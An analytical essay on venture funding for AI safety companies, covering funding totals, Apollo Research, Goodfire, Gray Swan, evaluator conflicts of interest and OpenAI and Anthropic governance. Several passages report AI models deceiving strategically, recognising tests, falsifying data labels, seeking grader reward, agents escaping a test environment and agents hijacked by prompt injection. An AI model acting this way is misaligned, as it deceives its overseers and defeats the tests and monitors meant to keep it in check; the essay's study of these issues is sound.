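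Most of the companies sell ordinary security and management software for businesses that use AI. Two of the largest deals are especially poor examples of venture funding for safety. Airia's $100 million came from its co-founder, so it was founder wealth. LMArena, which raised $150 million, ranks models mainly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, a method that measures general quality more than safety. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* reports that investors valued LMArena at $1.7 billion, nearly three times its value eight months earlier.

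The list also omits Goodfire and the companies in Seldon's first batch, which together raised more than $10 million. The table adds them to the companies that come closest to doing safety research.

| What to count, January 2025 to March 2026 | Total |
|---|---|
| All 33 deals | $817m |
| All deals except Airia and LMArena | $567m |
| Evaluation and red-teaming companies, without LMArena | $57m |
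| Those companies plus Virtue AI, Vijil, Goodfire and Seldon's first batch | About $264m |

The last row comes to about $210 million a year, compared with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. Goodfire accounts for more than half of the $210 million. That total is too low in that it omits Goodfire's earlier rounds and Juniper's undisclosed investment in Apollo. But much of the testing it includes is for everyday weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Goodfire and Seldon's companies alone raised about $160 million. All these totals exclude Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, whose investors pay mainly for the development of powerful models.

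Investment under New Market Pitch's broad definition is growing fast, from $369 million in all of 2024 to $439 million in the first five months of 2026.

### Investors and programmes that specialise in safety

Generalist funds such as Lightspeed probably supply most of this money. Specialist investors mainly help companies get started, when a generalist may not understand the research.

Halcyon Futures and Juniper are clearly active. Halcyon gives grants to non-profits and buys shares in companies. Manifund reports that its investments run to $5 million, "and sometimes much more", and that it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which later received $500 million in funding. The $500 million can't simply be added to the venture total, because it includes non-profits and other fields. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes interests ranging from interpretability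 and AI control to medical treatments for pandemics. An online profile of Halcyon's founder, *Mike Mccormick*, dates the venture fund to 2025 and lists Goodfire, Gray Swan, Haize Labs and Lucid Computing as investments, but doesn't separate the fund's deals from his earlier ones.

Juniper started its first fund in 2024. Its second fund has invested in Apollo as well as Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for sensitive data. Juniper defines assurance broadly enough to include energy, computer hardware and insurance, according to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*.

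It is harder to tell how active Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures are in safety. Lionheart says it invests in the wise development of transformative technologies, and Mythos says it invests in "prosocial" ones. Both descriptions could cover many companies with no connection to safety research, so a founder would need to ask about recent deals. The Safe AI Fund, started by a former president of Y Combinator, has a clearer offer. Its first investments are $100,000 each, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*.

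Accelerators give new companies a few months of advice, contacts and often some money. Seldon, one such accelerator, planned to take five to ten teams in its second batch, from January to April 2026. When a commenter asked what difference the first batch had made, co-founder Esben Kran credited Seldon with at least $565,000 of direct investment, or roughly 6% of the $10 million the companies raised. Kran also said Seldon had made Workshop Labs' funding round possible and had kept out a predatory investor. These are Seldon's own estimates, but they are more informative about its effect than the total, much of which the companies might have raised anyway.

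The specialists are closely connected. Kran is also a partner at Juniper, one of Juniper's founders advises Seldon, and Workshop Labs went through Seldon's programme and later received money from Juniper. Lerner and Nanda worry that a few venture investors influence where a large share of the money for new technology goes. The problem may be worse in a field where the first two investors a founder meets already work together.

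Catalyze let founders choose between a company and a non-profit. Of the eleven organisations in its winter 2024/25 programme, at least seven had chosen to be non-profits or were leaning that way. The companies included TamperSec, which was building a box to detect physical tampering with AI chips and wanted up to $1.5 million from investors. A government or data-centre owner might buy one. Anchor Research, which wanted to study how AI agents behave over days or weeks, would most likely become a non-profit and sought between $50,000 and $200,000.

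Entrepreneurs First, which invests in people before they have a company, selects more strictly for commercial potential. At the *AI Security Hackathon*, which it ran with BlueDot, the organisers asked participants for something that would help with safety or security and was also "venture scalable". In October 2026 the two announced Fulcrum, a programme that begins with a seven-day online challenge. People who finish it can be considered for investment from Entrepreneurs First and for BlueDot's grants, which could fund a good idea that has no market. Constellation offers founding teams six months of office space and help with hiring in Berkeley, and takes no shares in return.

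### More capital

AE Studio, the consultancy that funds research from its profits, argued in 2024 that the field needed many more start-ups. Landes and Mawby made a similar case in March 2026. Neither wants companies to replace non-profits. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week*, a page about the programme that Landes helped start, says a non-profit is often the best choice for safety work and that business incentives fit such work well only "in rare cases".

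Landes and Mawby first point to the roughly $190 billion that venture investors put into AI in 2025. One new AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest safety funders give in a year. AE Studio adds that some people who would never donate to a charity will invest in a company. If the company succeeds, its founders and staff can fund others.

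But most of that $190 billion was never available to safety start-ups. Kevin Ryan, whose firm AlleyCorp backs young companies, told Fortune (2026) that the tens of billions going into Anthropic and OpenAI are in a separate category: "I don't think that's venture capital." The companies closest to safety research raised around 0.1% as much per year. Flapping Airplanes is also not a safety company, so its funding round shows what investors will pay for AI progress in general.

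Landes and Mawby also think companies are less exposed to one funder's change of mind because they can go to another investor. But a recession can affect all investors together. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, found that in recessions venture investors save cash for companies they already back and move towards less innovative firms that are closer to making a profit. A start-up doing long-term safety research would be among the first to lose funding. Venture capital still increases total funding for safety work that customers want, because Lightspeed's money would probably not have gone to a safety charity.

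### Faster hiring

Companies can offer staff equity, which non-profits can't. Landes and Mawby expect equity and the prestige of working on a widely used product to attract strong engineers. AE Studio says many people who want to support AI safety have technical skills that suit a wide range of companies, but lack the skills for independent research. A safety company could employ them, for example as programmers, when they might otherwise join a company that makes AI more powerful.

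Start-up equity is a weak attraction for anyone with an offer from a leading AI developer. Suppose an early employee owns 0.25% of one of the 20 companies in the hypothetical fund. The average exit is $150 million, so the shares are worth $375,000 on average. But they are worth nothing in 12 of the companies and at most $100,000 in another five. Only the $2 billion company makes the employee rich, with shares worth $5 million. Current Anthropic staff who pledged shares to charity may have given away more than that on average.

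Founders face the same odds with more at stake, because a fund can survive 12 failures and a founder has only one company. AE Studio suggested a trust in which safety start-ups would hold small stakes in one another. If the 20 founding teams each owned 40% of their company at exit and had put a twentieth of that into a common pool, the pool would hold 2% of every company:

$3 billion × 0.02 = $60 million,

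or $3 million for each team, including the 12 that failed. This could encourage founders to try ideas that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. Investors might object, since founders with a guaranteed payout have less reason to keep going when a company struggles.

### Influence through products

The third argument concerns what happens to research after it is done. Landes and Mawby compare AI with card payments, where a purchase passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network before it reaches the bank, and each of them can stop a fraud. A request to an AI application also passes through several companies' software, and a safety start-up can add a check at any of those points without persuading a leading developer to change its model. They add that governments can more easily require a safety measure that companies can already buy.

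Some of the worst dangers never reach those checkpoints. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, they did so inside the developer's own systems, where a filter sold to banks would have made no difference. A start-up could sell monitoring to the developers themselves, but it would again have only a handful of customers, any of which could cancel the contract or build its own version.

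A successful safety product might increase the danger from AI. Some businesses and governments currently hesitate to give AI agents more power because the agents are unreliable. If a start-up's monitor makes agents reliable enough for daily use, customers will deploy more of them, and AI developers will earn more money to spend on stronger models. The monitor might still miss the rare failures that matter most. A tool that only shows how often agents fail could instead make customers more cautious.

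AE Studio replied in 2024 that so many people already work on making AI more capable that safety start-ups would add almost nothing to the pace. One co-author of the reply guessed that avoiding work that might advance capabilities had slowed capabilities by at most 5% but had probably halved progress on safety, and offered no measurements for either guess. AE Studio also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. The survey is evidence of opinion in the field, but it doesn't show how much any particular product would speed up deployment.

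## How does venture funding change what gets researched?

Investors can affect research even though they rarely tell researchers what to study. A company that needs sales and eventually a large exit will tend to give staff and computing power to projects that bring those closer. The table lists six possible effects and the evidence each would leave.

| What could change | What one would expect to see after investment |
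|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Researchers drop questions that have no buyer and take up faults that trouble today's customers |
| Time horizon | Most projects finish before the next funding round, within a year or two |
| Publication | Fewer papers, later papers, or papers without the details a competitor could copy |
| Choice of customers | Staff spend less time on governments and the public and more on whoever pays best |
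| Hiring | The company adds engineers and salespeople faster than researchers |
| Criticism of AI companies | Findings are gentler about customers than about other developers |

Each of these changes can also happen for other reasons. When AI agents came into wide use, for example, non-profits began to study them too. Investors are more likely to be the cause if a change follows their investment (or comes just before it, while founders prepare to raise money), goes further than similar changes at grant-funded groups, and moves the research towards something the company sells.

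### Apollo Research before and after investment

Apollo Research is the most useful case because it worked for more than two years as a non-profit before it sold shares. It started in May 2023 to study models that hide their aims from their developers. At launch, it estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. It was already considering becoming a public benefit corporation, and wrote that the choice would depend partly on how much donors offered. Open Philanthropy gave it two grants, the first worth about $1.5 million (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and the second worth $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research General Support*).

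Apollo Research had customers long before it had investors. It reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had hired it to develop tests for deception, and that it had tried to break the safeguards on an OpenAI service before release. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo reported that it had people working on evaluation, interpretability and governance, and that it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release.

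In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and that a non-profit would find it hard to meet that demand at scale. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, but Apollo did not give the round's size. Several other investors, including Juniper Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures, specialise in safety. Donors still pay for Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

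Apollo Research seems to have moved toward basic questions, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if investors had shortened its time horizon. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that its scheming researchers now give basic science priority over evaluations. They want to know whether future models will have bad aims by default, and whether training against those aims will fail. Testing today's models became the second priority because the results can't be used to predict what the next generation will do. In December the company was still publishing basic research, including a post on why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common in a model, a question few customers would pay to have answered.

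The investors' money was meant instead for Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks actions such as leaking a password. The monitoring team's research and product halves exchange ideas, and its subjects range from leaked secrets to scheming. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* said Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens (pieces of text) a month by late 2026. So Apollo has taken up a problem with plenty of buyers, but this work has not visibly replaced its older research so far. That could change if Watcher grows much faster than the science team, and a list of papers would be slow to show it.

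One line of Apollo Research's work, interpretability, did disappear. The last interpretability paper listed in its *A Science of Scheming* is from February 2025, eleven months before the company announced its investors. Lee Sharkey, who had led that work, moved to Goodfire the same year. The investors could have caused this only if Apollo's managers were already reshaping the organisation for them.

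The same list can be used to check which customers Apollo chooses and whether it is willing to criticise them. It has 18 entries for tests of new models. Ten date from before the change of legal form, and eight of those ten involved OpenAI. Of the eight since then, five involved OpenAI, one Anthropic, one Meta and one Google DeepMind. Apollo's testing therefore became a little less concentrated on OpenAI, although the numbers are tiny.

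Apollo's findings haven't become obviously gentler. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. A year later it found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model before it. In September 2026 it could easily have given OpenAI a favourable verdict, because GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with the model, so it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

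The 36% figure also shows how much a reader's impression depends on which finding is the headline. In its July summary for Sol, Apollo said it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Frequent false labels are compatible with that finding because they are far from catastrophic, but someone who read only the July summary would not have guessed how often Sol would falsify labels in the September tests.

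Overall, Apollo is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about venture funding. But it announced the investment less than a year ago and has not yet had to report disappointing sales to its board.

### Goodfire, Gray Swan, Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, took money from investors almost from its start in 2024, so it has no grant-funded period for comparison. It aimed to make the inner workings of AI models understandable enough for people to repair and design them. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from a group that included Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026. Its first product, Ember, let customers see and adjust the internal patterns that correspond to concepts in a model. It has since worked on scientific models, for example with the Arc Institute on one trained on DNA, and with the company Prima Mente on signs of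 Alzheimer's disease in blood samples.

That choice of problems suits paying customers, but Goodfire has also funded research with no obvious buyer. In February 2025, Sharkey and others at Apollo published a way of splitting a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, into simpler parts that each do one job. That June, after the move to Goodfire, members of the same team published an improved version. Venture capital paid them to continue this slow and uncertain work, which they had begun with grants.

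Goodfire's latest contract is closer to what critics expect. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit Transluce as "embedded assessors", outsiders who work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", and that description seems fair.

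Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. At that price, the investors who bought in February at a valuation of a little over $1 billion would have received roughly four times their money within a year. By refusing, Goodfire remained able to work for OpenAI's rivals. It reportedly refused because it could be more valuable on its own, which might mean more useful to the world or worth more money later.

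Gray Swan's founders were doing research that suited its product before they started the company. In 2023 the founders, from Carnegie Mellon University, helped show that seemingly nonsensical strings of text could defeat the safeguards of ChatGPT and other chatbots. They started Gray Swan the next year to sell attack testing and defences. Its researchers continued to publish, including results that embarrassed potential customers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 leading AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

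Publishing successful attacks can help a company sell defences, because the attacks show customers why they need them. This gives companies an incentive to exaggerate the problems they can fix and ignore the rest. For example, a company that sells filters has little reason to study whether a model that resists every hijacking attempt might still have dangerous goals of its own.

Conjecture, a London company announced in 2022, is harder to interpret. It raised about $10 million from technology investors for alignment research and published several interpretability papers in its first year, one of them also by Sharkey. In 2023 it shifted its main effort to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. It also hoped to turn these systems into products. This looks like the predicted move from basic questions towards things that sell, but the founders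 presented it as a safer way to build AI.

Conjecture's publication policy is just as ambiguous. The company decided early on to keep research private by default because some results might speed up dangerous AI, but a company protecting trade secrets would do much the same. But Conjecture's record on criticism clearly contradicts the prediction. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and has campaigned for limits on AI companies ever since.

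Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is the extreme case for both time horizon and secrecy. It promised to build only a safe superintelligence, and said its business model left its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors will evidently wait for years if the possible return is large enough. Adekoya (2025) reports $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, two of the largest American venture firms, and a later round raised another $2 billion.

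But in its first year and a half, the company released no product and published no research papers. It therefore faced no pressure from customers for quick fixes, and outsiders couldn't check whether it was making AI safer. It is also trying to build the most capable system possible, so its investors' patience is weak evidence that they would wait as long for a mathematical theory of corrigibility, which would give them nothing to sell.

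### When an evaluator sells to the companies it evaluates

An evaluator that sells to AI developers has a conflict of interest even if nobody asks it to change a result. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) addresses part of this conflict. Under these rules, Apollo generally asks the companies it tests for a fair market price and refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments from those companies beyond its contracts, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off tests of that developer's models.

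These rules would stop a developer from buying a good result, but repeat business is harder to control. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year. One developer pays it $2 million for tests and $3 million for a monitoring tool. The test contract can guarantee the same fee whatever the evaluator finds. The developer can still let both contracts lapse after a harsh report, at a cost of

$2 million + $3 million = $5 million,

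or half the evaluator's income. The four rules Apollo has published don't mention product sales. This may not matter much yet, because Apollo describes Watcher's users as large international companies and growing firms that build agents. It does use praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders on its home page, however, and the goodwill of a company it tests is therefore already worth something in sales.

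An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that this kind of arrangement distorts findings. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants. A central fund paid those plants' auditors a fixed fee, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, and inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

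A biased AI evaluator would be harder to catch than a biased pollution auditor in Gujarat, because an inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring again the next day, and no such measurement exists for whether a model is scheming. But evaluators such as Apollo publish their methods and care about their standing with other researchers, while the Gujarat auditors sent their reports to a regulator.

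Non-profit evaluators avoid the financial part of the problem. METR's only funding besides donations is a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, but it still depends on AI companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. For example, METR offered companies a "silent exit option".

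Transluce's terms at OpenAI show how much control a developer can have over an assessment without paying the assessor. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can tell the public what access OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

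Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms are similar. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that OpenAI may request cuts to protect confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

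So the paid and unpaid evaluators face much the same limits on what they can see and publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The evaluators differ most in how much they would risk financially by protesting. If METR or Transluce withdrew in protest, it would lose access but no income. A company could also lose a customer, and might have to explain the loss to its investors.

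A non-profit's staff can also have personal reasons to go easy on developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent testing that Transluce plans to use in its report. The standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and it can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. If a developer offers to quadruple an evaluator's salary during a test, that evaluator has a larger personal conflict of interest than most employees of a company with one mid-sized contract. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, a weakness that affects non-profits most.

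Some of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, compete for the same work. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces staff who moved between these organisations, AI companies and major donors. Like the donors' shares in Anthropic, these ties show that bias is possible but don't show that any particular result was distorted. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But the rules don't take the choice of evaluator away from the company being tested, which was the main change in Gujarat.

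### Does safety work that sells also make AI more capable?

Customers like products that make a model more useful, so a company could end up selling ordinary AI progress as safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far the benchmarks that safety researchers used were already measuring ordinary AI progress.

They first needed a single capability score for each model. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted average of the scores that best captures the differences between models. This average accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, and they used it as the capability score.

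They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are reversed.

| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common misconceptions | About 80% |
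| ETHICS | Whether it recognises widely shared moral judgements | About 80% |
| Brier score | Accuracy and well-judged confidence together | About 95% |
| Calibration error | Well-judged confidence alone | About 20% |
| WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for building weapons | About −90% |

A developer could therefore raise its score on TruthfulQA or ETHICS just by training a more capable model, and report the result as safety progress. Of the two measures of confidence, the Brier score rewards a model for getting more answers right, so any gain in capability will improve it, while calibration error measures only whether a model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. On WMDP, more capable models were more dangerous, so progress there requires work separate from improving capability.

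A high correlation shows that capable models already do well on the benchmark, perhaps without any safety research, but it doesn't prove that research on the topic makes AI more capable. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far stronger. Ren and colleagues advised researchers to choose benchmarks where capability alone doesn't raise scores, and that advice is less dated than the individual numbers.

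Later evidence partly supports them. In Gray Swan's contest, Zou, Lin and colleagues found little correlation between an agent's resistance to hijacking and its size, its capability or the amount of computing it used for reasoning. Companies therefore seem able to sell protection that general progress in AI doesn't already provide, and customers want it because better models haven't solved the problem.

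A newer difficulty is that Astra may behave better in Apollo's tests because it recognises them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour may reflect a new ability rather than better aims. Apollo's researchers found in a July 2026 paper that the reinforcement learning used on developers' released models makes those models more inclined to seek whatever they believe a grader rewards. A vendor could sell training that lowers a model's score on misbehaviour tests, and the buyer would struggle to tell whether the model had become safer or only better at passing them.

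Goodfire's work at OpenAI falls between these cases. Finding out why a training run has gone wrong can both reveal a deceptive tendency and save a developer weeks of wasted computing. If a contract covers debugging as well as alignment, the developer pays for the work either way, and so has a reason to ask for help mostly with faults that make its models less useful.

### Slow research and private money in cancer medicine

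Five companies with short histories are too little evidence to show what venture capital does to a field. Founders also choose their investors. Apollo had been considering becoming a for-profit since 2023 and says it works with investors who support its mission, and Gray Swan's founders were studying attacks before they had anything to sell. Groups that want to work on theory usually don't approach venture funds. Because no one has assigned funding at random, a comparison between venture-funded and grant-funded labs is partly a comparison of the people who chose each route.

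Cancer research offers many more projects and a clearer measure of how long each takes. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), the economists Budish, Roin and Williams asked whether private companies avoid slow clinical trials. Companies normally patent a drug before they test it on patients, and a patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing. A company that needs three years to prepare and three more for a trial in people with advanced cancer has

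20 − 3 − 3 = 14 years

of protected sales. If it wanted to prevent cancer in healthy people, it might have to follow them for 15 years to see who lived longer, which would leave two years. The second drug could save more lives and still be a terrible investment.

Budish and colleagues combined a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with data on survival times for each type and stage of cancer. Trials that count deaths take longer when patients live longer, and the researchers found many fewer trials for those patients. There were more than 17,000 trials for recurrent cancers, which tend to kill quickly, and fewer than 500 for prevention.

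Patients with short survival might attract more research for other reasons, such as their more urgent needs, so Budish and colleagues made two further comparisons. Trials for leukaemia and other blood cancers can often use an early sign of success, such as blood counts, instead of waiting to count deaths. For those cancers, the shortage of research on patients who live longer was much smaller. The shortage was also greater in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans who developed cancer in a single year lost around 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

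Venture-backed safety companies also face deadlines, set by their next funding round and their investors' need for an exit. If drug companies neglect slow trials even with patent protection, start-ups without it would probably neglect slow safety research at least as much. But most of the private trials came from drug companies rather than venture funds, and the study couldn't fully separate the effect of limited patent terms from ordinary impatience. Many safety researchers also expect the decisive years to come soon. On that view, a 15-year project would be a poor choice even with unlimited grants, and venture investors' deadlines do less harm than they would in medicine.

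The result on blood cancers may be the most useful for AI safety. Private money moved into slower problems when companies had an early measurement that regulators accepted as a sign of the final outcome. Safety benchmarks serve the same purpose for AI companies and their investors, who can't wait to see whether a future system causes a disaster. A blood count is useful because doctors can check it against later deaths. Apollo reported in 2025 that its tests for the basic abilities behind scheming had only limited power to predict results on its own fuller scheming tests, which are still some distance from real behaviour. An investor who pays for progress on such a measure could get better scores without any reduction in the danger.

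## Can a company take investors' money and keep a safety mission?

Apollo Research, Goodfire and Anthropic are all public benefit corporations, so each has a legal purpose besides profit. That purpose becomes hard to keep when it conflicts with profit, for example when a test finds a dangerous ability in a model that customers are waiting for. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal protections for that situation, and have since raised very large sums from investors who expect a return.

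### Five legal protections

Weiss's 2026 law-review article, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examines company structures meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have used five devices for this purpose.

| Device | Who can enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors can defend almost any balance |
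| Cap on investors' profit | Whoever is owed the profit above the cap | Investors profit in other ways or negotiate the cap away |
| Control by a non-profit | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general | Staff and funders threaten to leave |
| Special voting shares | The people who hold them | The holders change their minds |
| Trust that elects directors | The trustees | Trustees know too little, or shareholders change the trust |

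Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law doesn't say how much weight each should get, so courts will rarely overrule directors who made an informed choice and had no personal stake in it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue over this balance, and they need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price, about 24,000 shares would be enough, which many investment funds own but most people an AI system might harm don't.

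Anthropic saw the same weakness, explaining that benefit corporation status allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Weiss thinks the status adds little even for careful directors, because ordinary company law already lets them put safety first if they can plausibly link it to long-term value. A company can also give the status up. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024.

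A profit cap limits how much an investor can receive. Under a cap of 100 times, an investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion, and any profit beyond that goes to somebody else, such as a charity. A venture fund that hopes to triple its money has little reason to behave differently under a cap that high.

A non-profit that controls a company can choose the company's directors and, through them, dismiss its managers. The non-profit's own directors must pursue its charitable purpose. If they neglect it, members of the public usually can't sue, and a state attorney general, who oversees thousands of other charities, is responsible for stepping in.

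Special voting shares separate control of a company from ownership. They are common among technology companies, and 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They protect founders from other shareholders, which helps a safety mission only if the founders care about it more than those shareholders do.

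A trust can give similar power to outsiders who own no part of the company. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to advance a goal and has no named beneficiaries, so nobody can sue the trustees as a beneficiary for neglecting humanity's interests.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Its supporters, including Amazon's cloud business and the investor Peter Thiel, committed $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. As a non-profit, it couldn't sell shares to pay for more computing.

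In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. This gave investors and employees a claim on future profits for the first time. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Weiss cites a report that the return on Microsoft's $1 billion investment from 2019 was capped at 20 times.

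The board of OpenAI's non-profit kept full control, and a majority of its members had to own no shares. Microsoft was not allowed a vote on the board, but it received a licence to OpenAI's technology, excluding artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks). By 2024 Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion, and it also supplied computing power.

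On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft announced that it would hire him to lead a new AI team. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

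The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run a laboratory without staff or computing. Money was probably only part of the reason employees revolted. They held rights to future profits that would have become worthless if the company collapsed, but many may have trusted Altman more than the board.

Investors drove the next change more directly. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that it change its structure and remove the profit cap within two years. That December it proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and give the non-profit a large shareholding instead of control. AI researchers, legal and financial experts and three Nobel laureates publicly asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. Musk was also suing to block it.

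OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed it in October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the company, and the two attorneys general did not object to the final terms. Investors now own ordinary shares whose value rises with the company's. The caps have apparently gone, although OpenAI has not published details.

Pressure for capital removed OpenAI's limit on profits but not the non-profit's control. The foundation gave up its claim to all profit above the caps and instead owns about a quarter of the company. The claim would have mattered most if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. The settlement may not be final. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change it because the structure made a stock-market listing difficult.

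### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about how it balanced safety against profit. They took investors' money from the start, but at first mostly from people who shared their concerns. The table combines figures from Weiss's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (Washington Examiner) and Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
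|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Round led by Jaan Tallinn | $124 million |
| April 2022 | Round led by Sam Bankman-Fried | $580 million |
| May 2023 | Round led by the venture firm Spark Capital | $450 million |
| May 2026 | Last private round, at a valuation of $965 billion | $65 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock-market listing and a private sale of shares | About $117 billion after fees |

The table leaves out many rounds between 2023 and 2026. Even the first round was about 11 times the median for a company at that stage, and the second about 25 times.

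A company can lose the protection of a friendly investor. FTX collapsed seven months after Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, and its bankruptcy administrators later sold its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's third round was the first led by a conventional venture fund, and by then the company could no longer count on its investors to share its founders' views. It adopted its Long-Term Benefit Trust with that round.

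### Who controls Anthropic?

The trust has places for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the special class of shares that gave the trust the right to elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority.

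The trust's appointees first made up a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, as Kingston notes, but one resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had still not filled the seat in early October. The trust's appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The agreement governing the trust was still secret then.

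Before the listing, the founders gained a second source of control through a single Class F share, held by a company the seven of them own. The share has no financial value but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and new share sales can't dilute that percentage. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

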